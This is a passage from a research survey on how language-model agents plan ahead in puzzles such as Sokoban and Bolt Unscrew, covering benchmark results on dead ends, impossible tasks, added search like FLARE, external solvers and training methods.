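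Sokoban results understate the model's difficulty reading images, because it loses so many levels even from text. Switching from text to images lowered its score by 7.6 percentage points in the single-turn Sokoban test and by 37.7 points in the interactive maze, where planning is easier. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) found a similar gap in a larger model, Claude Opus 4.7, which solved 31% of mazes from images and 90% from a correct text grid.

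### Asking whether the goal is out of reach

A model that makes a fatal push may have misjudged the resulting position or may not have considered it. A tester could separate these cases by showing the model the position after the push, in a new conversation, and asking whether the level can still be solved. If the model answers correctly, it could recognize the lost position but did not do so when choosing the move, and if it answers wrongly, it misjudges the position even when shown it. The test would need equal numbers of lost and solvable positions, because otherwise a model that always gave the same answer could score well. GridProbe does not include such a test, although its solver already produces the correct answers.

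*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) contains related questions about 13 planning domains. One task is to name a fact that can never become true from the current state, or to answer "None" if every fact can. For example, in a delivery problem where trucks cannot leave their city, a truck can never be at an address in another city. A second task is to name an action that can never become possible, such as loading a package into that truck at that address. A program checks an unfamiliar answer by running a planner with the fact, or the action's preconditions, as the goal.

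The action question is closer to recognizing a dead end. Let $R(s)$ be the set of states that the player can reach from $s$, and let $G$ be the set of facts that make up the goal. Then

$$s \text{ is a dead end} \iff \text{no } t \in R(s) \text{ has } G \subseteq t,$$

$$a \text{ is unreachable} \iff \text{no } t \in R(s) \text{ has } pre(a) \subseteq t.$$

Both require several facts to hold at once. In the earlier Sokoban dead end, two boxes against a wall share one goal square. Either box alone could reach it, so a question about a single fact would not reveal the dead end.

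Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, put the same questions to newer open models, including Qwen3.5-27B. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Name an unreachable fact | Name an unreachable action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 24 | 1 |
| o1-preview | 66 | 12 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 68 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 56.9 | 6.9 |

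Even the correct answers may not involve much lookahead. Of o1-preview's 16 correct answers about actions, nine were "None" and four recognized that a block cannot be placed on or removed from itself. Some unreachable facts are about properties that no action changes, so a model can identify such a fact without considering any future state.

The first four rows are also old, because Kokel and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. They limited most answers to 1,000 tokens (4,000 for GPT OSS), which leaves a reasoning model little room to reason. The limit doesn't fully explain the poor results, since Qwen3.5-27B had up to 32,768 tokens and still did badly. But Huang and colleagues tested no proprietary models, and Corrêa and colleagues' results show that the strongest models have since become much better at finding plans. The table is therefore a poor guide to how GPT-6.1 or Gemini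 3.8 Flash would answer questions about a Sokoban position.

These questions are also harder because they ask for an example. When Huang and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about a given action, the models were right 63.0% of the time on average, compared with 2.8% when they had to name an action themselves. For facts, the models scored 76.9% on yes-or-no questions and 28.5% when they had to name one. Guessing would score about 50% on the yes-or-no version, so the models were only modestly good at it, but judging one position is clearly easier than finding an impossible fact among many.

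A model may give a wrong verdict even when its internal activations contain usable information about the position. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of Qwen3.5 models to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. On the question about facts, the classifier was right and the model's own verdict was wrong in about a quarter of cases.

Models also rarely point out on their own that a goal is impossible. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave systems built on older models, including GPT-4o, the option to declare a task unsolvable. The systems did so in only 32 of 360 attempts at tasks with no solution, and almost never on solvable tasks. Systems that assumed every task had a solution would produce nearly the same results, so these numbers don't measure how well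 the models could judge a position if asked directly.

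## Testing agents on puzzles that can be lost without warning

In GridProbe, the Sokoban test by Zhang and colleagues, a solver ends the game as soon as a push makes the level unsolvable, so the model never has to notice the loss. Most games continue after the player reaches a dead end, a state from which the player can't reach the goal without restarting or undoing moves. An agent then has to realize that the board is lost, decide to restart, and play differently. Restarting lets it recover from the mistake but takes time.

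*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under these conditions in September 2026, using 114 levels of six puzzle games played in a web browser. The agents saw screenshots and acted by clicking, dragging and pressing keys. The prompt contained an instruction to complete the levels but no explanation of the rules.

| Game | What the player does | Levels | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
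| Bolt Unscrew | Moves screws between holes until every board has come off | 16 | Yes |
| Nut and Bolt | Sorts colored nuts until each stack is full and has one color | 13 | Yes |
| Rush Hour | Slides vehicles aside to let one out | 30 | No |
| Truck Escape | Chooses the order in which vehicles leave | 5 | No |
| Maze Paint | Slides through a maze until every cell is painted | 30 | No |
| Color Connect | Joins matching colors with paths that do not overlap | 20 | No |

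The researchers grouped the levels into 16 objectives, each consisting of one game at one difficulty. An agent had 60 minutes per objective and had to solve each level before it could reach the next. It also had to find the restart button and decide when to use it.

### The scarce holes in Bolt Unscrew

In Bolt Unscrew, screws hold boards in place, and the player can move a screw only into one of a few free holes. Each move that doesn't release a board uses up a hole, but releasing a board can make holes available again. If the player fills the last hole without releasing a board, no screw can move and the level is lost. The game doesn't indicate this, and further clicks have no effect.

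A made-up level shows how an early move can make a puzzle unsolvable. In this level, each board blocks the holes behind it until it falls. Board X hangs on three screws, and board Y hangs on two and also covers an unused hole. Two other holes are free.

| | Free holes if the player starts with Y | Free holes if the player starts with X |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 |
| After one move | 1 | 1 |
| After two moves | 3, because Y has fallen | 0, and the player is stuck |

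When Y falls, it uncovers the unused hole and the two its screws left, which is just enough space for X's three screws. Starting with X loses because it leaves one hole, which isn't enough to release either board. After one move, however, a player who started with X and one who started with Y have each moved one screw and have one hole left. To choose correctly, a player has to count how many screws must be removed from each board and how many holes its fall will uncover.

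Nut and Bolt has a similar constraint. The player moves the top nuts of one color onto a matching nut or an empty bolt, and can run out of storage space. The game has undo and restart buttons. In both games, a lost position may still have legal moves, so the player can keep playing without noticing the loss.

### Scores with and without code

A person played each objective once under the same conditions and completed all 16. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, completed 15. The six games count equally, so its success rate was 91.7%. It missed only Bolt Unscrew Hard, which no agent completed. It solved three of that objective's eight levels and reached the fourth with two minutes left.

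Ten general-purpose models also played in a second setting, where they could write and run programs. These are their success rates on objectives, with the number of Bolt Unscrew Hard levels they solved:

| Model | No code: objectives | No code: Bolt Hard levels | With code: objectives | With code: Bolt Hard levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.7% | 3 of 8 | 91.7% | 4 of 8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.8% | 2 | 80.0% | 0 |
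| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.1% | 2 | 88.3% | 1 |
| Kimi-k3 | 56.7% | 0 | 70.6% | 2 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 53.9% | 0 | 76.1% | 1 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 0 | 67.2% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 48.3% | 1 | 45.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.0% | 0 | 39.4% | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33.9% | 0 | 36.1% | 0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 33.9% | 0 | 39.4% | 1 |

Without code, seven of the ten models completed no objectives above medium difficulty. Four other models, three of them from the Qwen3-VL family, completed no objectives at all.

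Chaining the levels together makes small differences in the success rate per level look large. Kimi-k3 solved 92.6% of the levels it reached in the ten-level objectives. If it had that chance on every level independently, it would complete all ten about 46% of the time, and it did so in four of eight objectives. Some of the weaker models also gave up early. GPT-5.6 Luna quit all ten of the objectives it failed without code, typically after about seven of the available 60 minutes, so these failures are weak evidence about its planning.

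The scores with code mix visual puzzle-solving with programmed search. An agent can copy the board into a program, have the program search for a solution, and replay the moves as clicks, so the program does the looking ahead. In GPT-5.6 Sol's runs with code, only 8.5% of steps consisted purely of looking at the screen or using the mouse and keyboard, compared with 65.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The rules allowed programmed search, and the researchers found no sign that any agent had read the game's source code or hidden data.

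Programs also save time. Without code, GPT-5.6 Sol was still working on the last of ten Maze Paint Hard levels when its hour ran out. With code, it finished all ten in about 18 minutes, usually with three or four tool calls per level: one to copy the board and search, one to replay the moves, and one to go to the next level. On levels that a model solved in both settings, code typically cut the time to 60% of what it took without code. An agent that does better with code may therefore have been able to find the solutions without it, only too slowly.

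The reason code didn't solve Bolt Unscrew Hard is less obvious. The researchers mention recurring search programs for Maze Paint, Nut and Bolt, and Color Connect, whose positions are easy to write down as grids or stacks. A program for Bolt Unscrew would need data on which screws hold which boards and what each falling board uncovers. If the agent can't read this from the picture, a search program won't help much.

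### What happens at a dead end

Zhang, Lu and colleagues investigated why agents fail by restoring saved positions and changing one thing at a time. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol and repeated some tests with GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna.

On the first level of Bolt Unscrew Hard, a known solution and GPT-5.6 Sol's usual attempt both remove four boards in the first three moves and have two free holes left. The solution's next move releases three more boards and opens another hole. The model instead fills the two remaining holes and gets stuck with 20 of the 24 boards still attached. It followed this path in 10 of 12 retries.

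The researchers then gave the model 24 positions that were already lost. In some runs they gave it no extra information, in others they told it that the board was lost, and in a third set they also named the restart button. Each run lasted up to five minutes.

| Message to the model | Restarted promptly | Returned to a playable board | Blamed a failed click |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
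| The board is lost and needs recovery | 22 | 23 | 3 |
| The same, plus the name of the restart button | 22 | 22 | 5 |

When no message appeared, the model usually treated a rejected move as a misplaced click and tried another hole. Missed clicks are common when software operates a screen, so this is a reasonable first guess, but it becomes less plausible with each failed attempt. The model often failed to work out the real cause, but it gave a correct explanation, such as that the holes were full, before seven of its eight unaided recoveries.

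However, the message also included the sentence "Recovery is required before progress can continue", which is close to an instruction to restart. The jump from 8 to 23 recoveries shows that the model could find and use the restart button, but not that a plain diagnosis would have been enough. In a better comparison, the model would be told only that no sequence of moves could now solve the level.

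The model never restarted unnecessarily in 24 runs from solvable positions, half of which included a message confirming that the level was still solvable. In a smaller test with six lost positions per model, GPT-5.6 Terra recovered unaided from five, GPT-5.6 Sol from two and GPT-5.6 Luna from none. The ability to notice a loss may therefore vary a good deal between models of the same generation. GPT-5.6 Terra was better at it than GPT-5.6 Sol despite solving fewer puzzles overall.

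In Nut and Bolt, none of the three models recovered in any of 27 runs, with or without the message. The lost boards in these runs still allowed moves, unlike the lost Bolt Unscrew positions in these tests, so the failures might reflect an inability to recognize such boards as lost. But they are a poor guide to what agents do in a full game. In the main test, agents reached dead ends in 83 Nut and Bolt attempts, and all but three of these attempts ended in a restart or an undo. Those figures aren't directly comparable with the 27 runs because they include all the models and the setting with code.

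### Losing the same way twice

Restarting helps only if the next attempt is different. GPT-5.6 Sol returned to a playable board in 45 of the runs with a message, but in 34 of those it created another dead end, typically about two minutes after restarting. In 29 of the 34, it made some progress before the new dead end.

The researchers tested whether remembering the failed attempt would help. They restarted the level after a failure and gave the models one of three kinds of memory:

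- nothing from before the restart;
- the history of the failed attempt;
- a summary that the model had written itself, covering what went wrong and what to try next.

None of the 126 retries solved the level. Of the 72 retries with GPT-5.6 Sol, 79% ended in exactly the same dead end as the original attempt. Runs with the full history returned to the old dead end at least as often as runs with no record of the failure, where some repetition is unsurprising because the model sees the same board again.

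GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries help to explain this. In all 24, the model blamed execution errors or missing observations, and it never mentioned that the free holes had run out. It never proposed a different plan, and in 15 summaries it recommended continuing with the old one. Many of the recorded histories stopped before the final stuck position, so the model sometimes lacked the clearest evidence of what had gone wrong. But several of these histories already showed full holes, and the model missed that evidence.

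The zero completions are weaker evidence than the repeated dead ends, because the retries also had a five-minute limit. The known solution to the first hard level takes 16 screw moves, or 32 clicks, since each screw must be selected and then placed. The longest run in the dead-end test had 24 actions. If each click counted as an action, the model would not have had time to finish the level. Because no retry succeeded under any condition, the experiment also can't show whether memory would help on a level the model had some chance of solving.

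In the main test with code, GPT-6 Astra eventually changed its approach on the fourth level of Bolt Unscrew Hard. It got stuck on its first five attempts without removing a board, but cleared the level on its eighth. The human player made the same mistake on the first attempt, then changed the opening, removed 12 of the 14 boards on the second and finished on the third. The human changed plans sooner, but this compares only one person on one level.

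### Whether the agents knew the rules

The agents received no rules, so they might have reached dead ends because they didn't understand the game. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a card with each game's rules. With the card, the model could correctly state 88% of the rules by the end of a session, up from 43% without it, but it completed only 60% of the levels, up from 50%. Across the three GPT-5.6 models, the card raised completion by about nine percentage points, with large differences between objectives.

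Not knowing the rules therefore explains some of the failures but not most of them. In 16 sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol could state every rule correctly at the end, yet it left levels unsolved in seven of them. The rules describe what a single move does but not which board to release first, so they give less guidance than the Checker Jumping prompt that listed the patterns to avoid.

In the three-model test, a program that handled the menus and moved the agent to the next level made little difference, so navigating the game was apparently not the main obstacle for these models.

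### Do agents see only visible progress?

Zhang, Lu and colleagues conclude that agents judge a move by its visible progress rather than by the options it leaves open. The Bolt Unscrew retries support this most directly. When only one hole was free, 55 of 73 moves filled it and ended the level.

But the models' explanations complicate this reading. For 28 of the 55 fatal moves, the model wrote that the move would release a board, which, if true, might well have opened more holes. In these cases, the model predicted what would happen next but got it wrong. It may have misread which screws held the board, for instance. The researchers argue that reading the screen more accurately would probably not be enough, because the number of holes a move will use up isn't shown on the screen. For these 28 moves, however, it could have been enough.

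The researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the model, before each move, whether the move would release a board and how many holes would then be free. If the model answered correctly and still filled the last hole, it would be ignoring its future options. A wrong answer would suggest that it had mispredicted the result of the move.

Maze Paint has no dead ends, but the last unpainted cells can be reached only by crossing painted ones, so a player must make moves that show no progress. When little of the board was left to paint, agents that eventually failed returned to an earlier position on 30% of their moves, compared with 6% for agents that succeeded. This fits the idea that agents struggle without visible progress, though the failed levels may also have been harder. The repeated positions resemble the loops in Su and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi experiment.

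Nut and Bolt is evidence against the conclusion holding generally. Starting from the same position on its hardest level, GPT-6 Astra needed 65 changes to the stacks and no restarts, while the human needed 431 changes and 17 restarts. The researchers' explanation is that Nut and Bolt mainly requires keeping track of visible stacks, whereas Bolt Unscrew requires preserving free holes. But running out of storage space also hurts players in Nut and Bolt, and keeping a bolt empty isn't visible progress any more than keeping a hole free is. GPT-6 Astra evidently preserved enough space, whether by looking ahead or by following a good sorting method. Another possible difference is that moving a nut has a much more predictable result than removing a screw.

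The human player is also a weak standard for comparison. The human reached a dead end in 52 of 69 Bolt Unscrew attempts (75%), while agents did so in 173 of 439 (39%). The agents' lower rate doesn't mean they planned better, because the human played all the hard levels and agents often stopped early. But the human, who didn't foresee most of the dead ends either, did better by continuing to try new approaches after a loss, which took 52 restarts and 2,500 mouse presses on Bolt Unscrew Hard.

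The controlled tests also used only GPT-5.6 models, which are older and weaker than GPT-6 Astra. The tests are good evidence that those models often failed to diagnose a dead end and repeated the plan that caused it. They don't show that newer models have this problem to the same degree, or that a single weakness explains the results in all six games.

### Recognizing an impossible task

Sometimes the goal is unreachable from the start, so restarting won't help and the agent should stop. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested this in October with GPT-5.5. They took tasks that an agent could complete using computer commands and changed them so that it should not. One changed task asked the agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed.

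GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 altered tasks but responded correctly in only 26, meaning that it formally abandoned the task for the right reason and did not invent a result. Noticing the obstacle did not always lead the agent to stop, just as a player might suspect that a board is lost and keep playing. The strict scoring accounts for part of the gap, since an agent could also fail by giving the wrong reason or using the wrong procedure.

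The researchers then searched for better instructions and control programs without retraining the model. On the tasks used in the search, correct responses rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. In a separate customer-service test, a similar search produced no improvement on new impossible tasks, and success on new possible tasks fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. A test should include both possible and impossible tasks, because an agent that learns to give up more often may give up on tasks it could have completed.

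*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this requirement into its scoring. It uses 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. An agent scores only if it handles both correctly, so always acting or always refusing would score zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back.

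Some agents made the equivalent of a fatal move. In one task, the user asked the agent to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models canceled the flight before pointing out the problem. They would have avoided this by checking the whole request first. When the warning sign appeared only during the task, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool's output, so most of these failures did not come from missing information.

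It is unclear which kinds of impossible task are hardest. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that models were much better at detecting explicit contradictions than missing information, and that open models did particularly badly when a necessary tool was missing. Liu and colleagues found that missing tools were the easiest problem for their agents and contradictory instructions were among the hardest. The two tests used different models and tasks, so neither ranking necessarily applies more generally.

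More reasoning can help a model recognize an impossible goal when doing so requires a search. *From Pixels to BFS* tested GPT-5.4 on 28 mazes with no route to the exit. Without reasoning, it misclassified 25 of them as solvable, but with a medium amount of reasoning it misclassified only six. A model has to rule out every route to show that a maze is unsolvable, while finding one route is enough to show that it is solvable.

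### Acting without looking

The other October tests, in which Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that systems rarely recognized impossible tasks, also examined whether agents check the current state before acting. On the solvable tasks, each model either wrote a full plan in advance or worked as an agent that could request the current state and take one action at a time. An action that wasn't possible in the current state ended the attempt.

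Working step by step should have been at least as easy, because an agent could read the full task with four requests, make a complete plan and then carry it out. If the shortest plan has $L$ actions, this takes $L + 5$ steps including the final submission, which is always within the limit of 20 or $3L$ steps, whichever is larger.

GPT-4o had the best result in both settings, but its score fell from 31 of 40 tasks with a complete plan to 16 of 40 as an agent. The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although they were advised to do so when unsure. Of the failed attempts on solvable tasks, 84% ended with an impossible action.

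The lack of checking can't be the whole explanation, because the models that planned in advance couldn't check the state at all. The researchers suspect that the agents started acting before they had a complete plan. The models were old and not trained for reasoning, so the results are a poor guide to how current agents would perform.

These results don't necessarily conflict with GridProbe, where GPT-6.1 solved far more levels when it saw the board during play. GridProbe shows the new board automatically, and an impossible move there only wastes a turn. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend having a program block impossible actions so that agents can recover from them, though they haven't tested whether agents would. In Su and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi test, blocking illegal moves did not stop the models from going in circles.

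## Adding search or training to find out what is missing

When an agent fails a level, there are often several possible explanations, and watching it play doesn't always show which is correct. Another approach is to add the ability that seems to be missing and see whether the success rate rises.

Suppose a model must do three things to solve a level, and that its success at each is independent of the others. It reads the board correctly on 30% of levels, applies the rules correctly on 90% and finds a plan on 20%, so it solves 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 5.4% of levels. Perfect reading would raise this to 18%, perfect planning to 27%, and both together to 90%. But if the model never applied the rules correctly, help with reading or planning would not raise its score. If help with an ability makes no difference, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model already had the ability.

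If a model does better with added search or training, we know that the addition helped, but not what the model does without it. An agent that wins more often with a search program attached may have searched badly before, or not at all, or it may only have benefited from more attempts.

### How FLARE passes later outcomes back

Wang and colleagues, who proved that a greedy player can do arbitrarily badly, also built a system that adds search to a language model. They call it FLARE (Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation) and compare it with three simpler ways of choosing a move. A made-up game shows how the four differ. The player makes three moves, each with a reward, and wants the highest total:

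| Path | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B, then B1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| C, then C1 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 13 |
| C, then C2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The greedy player takes A, which has the best first reward and nothing after it.

*Beam search* keeps a fixed number of partial plans, ranked by their rewards so far. If that number is two, it keeps A and B after the first move and discards C. It ends with B, for a total reward of 7.

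Short lookahead simulates a few moves for each option, making the greedy choice at every move after the first. With two moves of lookahead, A scores 5, B scores 7 and C scores 4, so this method also picks B. Simulating a third move wouldn't help, because the greedy choice after C is C2.

FLARE tries several continuations of each option, scores each one as a whole, and passes the score back to every move that led there. If it tries C1 and C2 once each, C gets an average of (13 + 4)/2 = 8.5, which already beats B. It decides where to search next by choosing the action $a$ in state $s$ with the highest value of

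$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)+1}}.$$

$Q$ is the average score so far, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favors moves that have scored well, and the second favors moves that the search has rarely tried. More of the simulations after C will therefore go to C1, pulling C's average toward 13. The agent then makes only the first move and searches again from the new state. This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which is used in chess and Go programs.

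In the real system, a language model proposes up to eight actions per state, and FLARE runs 16 simulations up to three moves deep. A language model also scores the simulated paths by comparing them with one another, so the search depends on that model's judgment.

On the small one-box Sokoban board, the fatal left push takes one move and the good upward push takes three. Both leave the box two squares from the goal, and the shortest plan takes seven moves. A three-move search would reach both pushes but not the solution, so it would choose correctly only if the scoring model gave a lower score to the position with the box in a corner.

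### Results with FLARE

Wang and colleagues compared the four strategies mainly on the linked-fact questions that they also used to study traps. They gave the agent a part of the network that was certain to contain a path to the answer. The first three columns show the percentage of correct answers on three question sets, averaged over four models and two agent programs:

| Strategy | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Took a trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error |
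|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 | 55.6 | 5.4 |
| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 | 71.9 | 11.4 |
| Short lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 23.6 | 22.4 |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 | 17.8 | 29.7 |

FLARE did best on every measure. With it, the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B beat GPT-4o using a greedy strategy in five of six comparisons and came within 0.1 points in the other. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gains, because the greedy strategy hardly improved with a larger token budget, and beam search and short lookahead soon leveled off.

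The trap rates are less impressive than they look. The greedy player's high rate results partly from how traps were defined, because the researchers counted an action as a trap only if it ranked near the top by the same immediate score that the greedy player uses. Beam search fell into more traps than the greedy player but answered more questions correctly, so accuracy must depend on more than avoiding traps at the first step.

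The experiment shows that search helps these models, none of which is a reasoning model. Wang and colleagues go further and treat step-by-step reasoning in general as a greedy policy. That description doesn't fit a model that rejects a move in its chain of thought after finding a problem with it.

In the text game ALFWorld, a plausible action can make a household task impossible. With GPT-4o-mini, a standard agent completed 61.3% of tasks, tree search that committed to a whole plan completed 73.5%, and FLARE, which searches again after every action, completed 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning completed 77.4% without an added search program. On 200 tasks, it would trail FLARE by less than one task. The comparison is loose because the trained agent was presumably a different model, but it gives little support to the claim that reliable planning needs explicit search while the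 agent is acting.

### Checkers and solvers outside the model

An external program can check a model's plan or find one for it. A model with a checker still has to propose the solution, while a model with a solver only has to describe the puzzle correctly.

*SokoBench* cites earlier Sokoban results by Valmeekam and colleagues, in which OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 10 to 12% of levels alone and about 43% in a setup called LLM-Modulo. *SokoBench* describes this setup as the model generating plans for an external planner to execute, while *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) describes it more generally as using external verifiers to check a model's proposals. The smaller o1-mini solved only about 10% with the same kind of help, so the external program evidently was not enough by itself.

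The large rise to 43% may have little to do with better planning. If a model solves 11% of levels per attempt and a perfect checker lets it try again after each failure, five independent attempts would solve about 44%. This comparison is rough, because attempts at the same level are not independent and feedback may improve later ones, but it shows that a checker can raise the score a great deal without improving any single attempt. The results are for a model from 2024.

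*SokoBench* also tested GPT-5-mini with a solver on its one-box corridors. The model received a correct PDDL description of Sokoban's rules and only had to describe the particular corridor. A program checked the description, and a conventional planner then searched for a solution. If something went wrong, the model could revise its description, but the process stopped after three failed attempts.

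Accuracy improved modestly and fell more slowly with length, but the model still failed on many long corridors. Syntax errors caused only seven failures in 320 runs. In most of the other failures, the model described the corridor incorrectly, often making it too short, and the planner correctly solved the corridor it was given. The planner did all the looking ahead, so a lack of search can't explain these failures. Vertical corridors remained harder than horizontal ones, which also suggests that the model had trouble reading the map.

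Using the solver required a separate skill. DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku had trouble writing coherent descriptions or using the tools, so the researchers reported results only for GPT-5-mini. A model that can't use an aid such as the solver may still lack the ability the aid was meant to supply.

### Correcting the first mistake

Kumar and Cohen tried to improve rule-following without a checker at test time. They asked a model to write out its reasoning as if it were running a program, with separate steps for listing the legal moves, choosing one and updating the state. The prompt described these steps but didn't include the code.

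On each practice problem, a program found the first illegal move in the model's answer and added a correct example to the prompt. For instance, if the model tried to walk east into a wall from square (3, 4), the new example would list the legal moves from that square. The program stopped at the first illegal move because every later move started from an undefined state. After 60 practice problems, the researchers froze the prompt and tested it on 100 new ones.

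These percentages are for DeepSeek V3, a model without a long chain of thought. A plan is valid if it contains no illegal moves, and it solves the problem if it also reaches the goal.

| Puzzle | Valid before | Solved before | Valid after | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 grid with two rooms | 40 | 33 | 89 | 89 |
| 10×10 maze | 20 | 16 | 40 | 21 |
| Blocksworld, five blocks | 50 | 48 | 68 | 66 |
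| Sokoban, one box | 19 | 13 | 46 | 20 |

In Blocksworld, almost every valid plan solved the problem, both before and after the corrections. Illegal moves were the main obstacle, so reducing them was enough to raise the score. In Sokoban, valid plans became much more common, but the number of solved levels rose by only seven, which could be chance. Fewer than half of the valid plans reached the goal.

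The maze shows a similar gap even though a player can always walk back out of it, so dead ends may not explain the gap in Sokoban. Some plans may have gone the wrong way or stopped too soon. In every puzzle here except Blocksworld, the program could also correct the first legal move that was not on a shortest path, so some examples contained information about planning as well as the rules.

Kumar and Cohen report that the share of valid plans entering a trap fell from 50% to 10% after 210 practice problems. They measured this on "Sokoban Grid", which has Sokoban's walls but no boxes. A player can therefore undo every step, so the puzzle has no dead ends in the usual sense, and the drop is not evidence that the model learned to avoid fatal pushes. The traps may have been marked squares, since the prompts for some other methods mention "deadzones" to avoid.

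In one comparison, a checker at test time did not help DeepSeek V3 with Sokoban. The checker identified the step that failed, and the model could revise its plan once. The model solved no levels, and only 3% of its plans were valid.

### Training on solved levels

Training can also supply an ability, although it's harder to tell which ability it has supplied. Zhang and colleagues trained the language part of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 8,000 new Sokoban levels paired with a solver's solutions, then tested the model again on GridProbe. In the interactive version with text boards, the model's success rate fell from 32.4% to 18.7% (from 73 levels to 42), and the number of dead ends rose from 135 to 159.

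The model's error in predicting the solver's answers kept falling during training, but its success on a separate set of levels fell from 7.0% to 3.0%. Success probably fell partly because the solutions show only the pushes that the solver chose. They don't include tempting pushes that would have lost the level or explain why those pushes were wrong. The trained model also gave more moves per turn (2.76 on average, up from 2.29), so it saw the board less often.

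This is good evidence that copying solutions is a poor way to teach this model Sokoban, but the model might still learn to look ahead from different training.

Training only the image-processing part on board reading, as described earlier, gave a much clearer result. The model's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 89.3% at predicting a single move from an image, and from 43.1% to 67.9% at tracking the player. In single-turn mazes, which it had not trained on, its success rate from images rose from 13.8% to 67.1%. The reasoning part had not changed, so misreading must have caused many of the earlier mistakes.

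The related model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct lacked several abilities, so teaching it the rules could not raise its final score. Training on the rules raised its single-move accuracy on text boards from 22.0% to 98.7%, but it still solved almost no levels. A separate version, trained on board reading and on the rules from images, located every marked square and correctly predicted 84.3% of single moves from images. However, it tracked the player correctly only 1.5% of the time and solved no levels from images.

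### Training on failures and recovery

*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) includes failed attempts in the training data. A model first learns from correct solutions. It then tries its own continuations, and a checking program marks where they go wrong. Each failed branch becomes a training example of going back to the point where the branch left the correct path. When the model goes back during a test, the program removes the failed steps and can leave a short note about what went wrong.

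The researchers first used networks in which the model is shown only the moves available from its current position. Some paths lead to dead ends that can't be detected in advance. A model with 0.6 billion parameters solved 3.8% of the networks after training on correct solutions alone. When the training data also included failed branches, it solved 76.5%, and nearly half the times it backtracked, it returned to exactly the choice that had led to the dead end.

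This task tests recovery rather than lookahead, because even a perfect planner can't foresee a hidden dead end. It also lets the player go back, like Sokoban with an undo button. In a game without undo, skill at recovery would help only if the model tried moves in its chain of thought before making them.

Blocksworld is a closer comparison because the model can see the whole problem. A larger model, Qwen3-4B, solved 29.4% of the test problems after training on correct solutions and 50.4% after the full method. The paper's abstract gives the gain as 13 points, but its results table shows 21. Some test problems needed about 40 actions, although the model had trained only on problems that needed at most 16.

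Going back explains only part of this gain. Across three runs, the full method solved nearly 700 problems that the comparison model did not, and going back helped with just over 11% of them. The rest of the gain presumably came from other effects of the extra training, such as seeing more valid continuations. In separate tests on small Sudoku puzzles, more training on failures improved the model's choice of where to return but usually lowered the number of puzzles it solved.

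### Training on reward

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts without showing it a solution. Sokoban is a common choice for this training because a program can generate levels and check the result. *RAGEN* (2025) is a system for training agents in this way, and uses Sokoban as its example of planning with irreversible moves. Here is the first level in RAGEN's *Sokoban Environment*, a page of its documentation, redrawn with the symbols used earlier:

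```
######
#  @ #
# $. #
###  #
######
######
```

The shortest plan is left, left, down, right. The model in the example first answers left, down, up, and walls block the last two moves. From there it answers left, down, right and wins. Going down and then left would be fatal because it would push the box into a corner, but even a greedy player would avoid that push because it moves the box toward the wrong side, so success on levels like this shows very little lookahead.

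Other experiments also use short games. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) trained a model on 6×6 boards and found that rewarding individual turns as well as the final result helped. The agent had at most three turns of three moves each, so it could not solve any level that needed more than nine moves.

The choice of reward can encourage greedy play. In the original RAGEN scheme, each box on a goal earned points, so a model could gain by pushing one box onto a goal even if that blocked another. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) replaced this with a reward for placing all the boxes and a small reward for using the right answer format. The researchers made the change because the original rewards varied too much, but it also removes the direct reward for a greedy push.

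The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on an equal mix of ordinary levels and levels that allowed only two moves more than the shortest plan. Two extra moves are enough to take one wrong step and reverse it, but not to explore further. They caution that this experiment doesn't necessarily test generalization to new kinds of problem.

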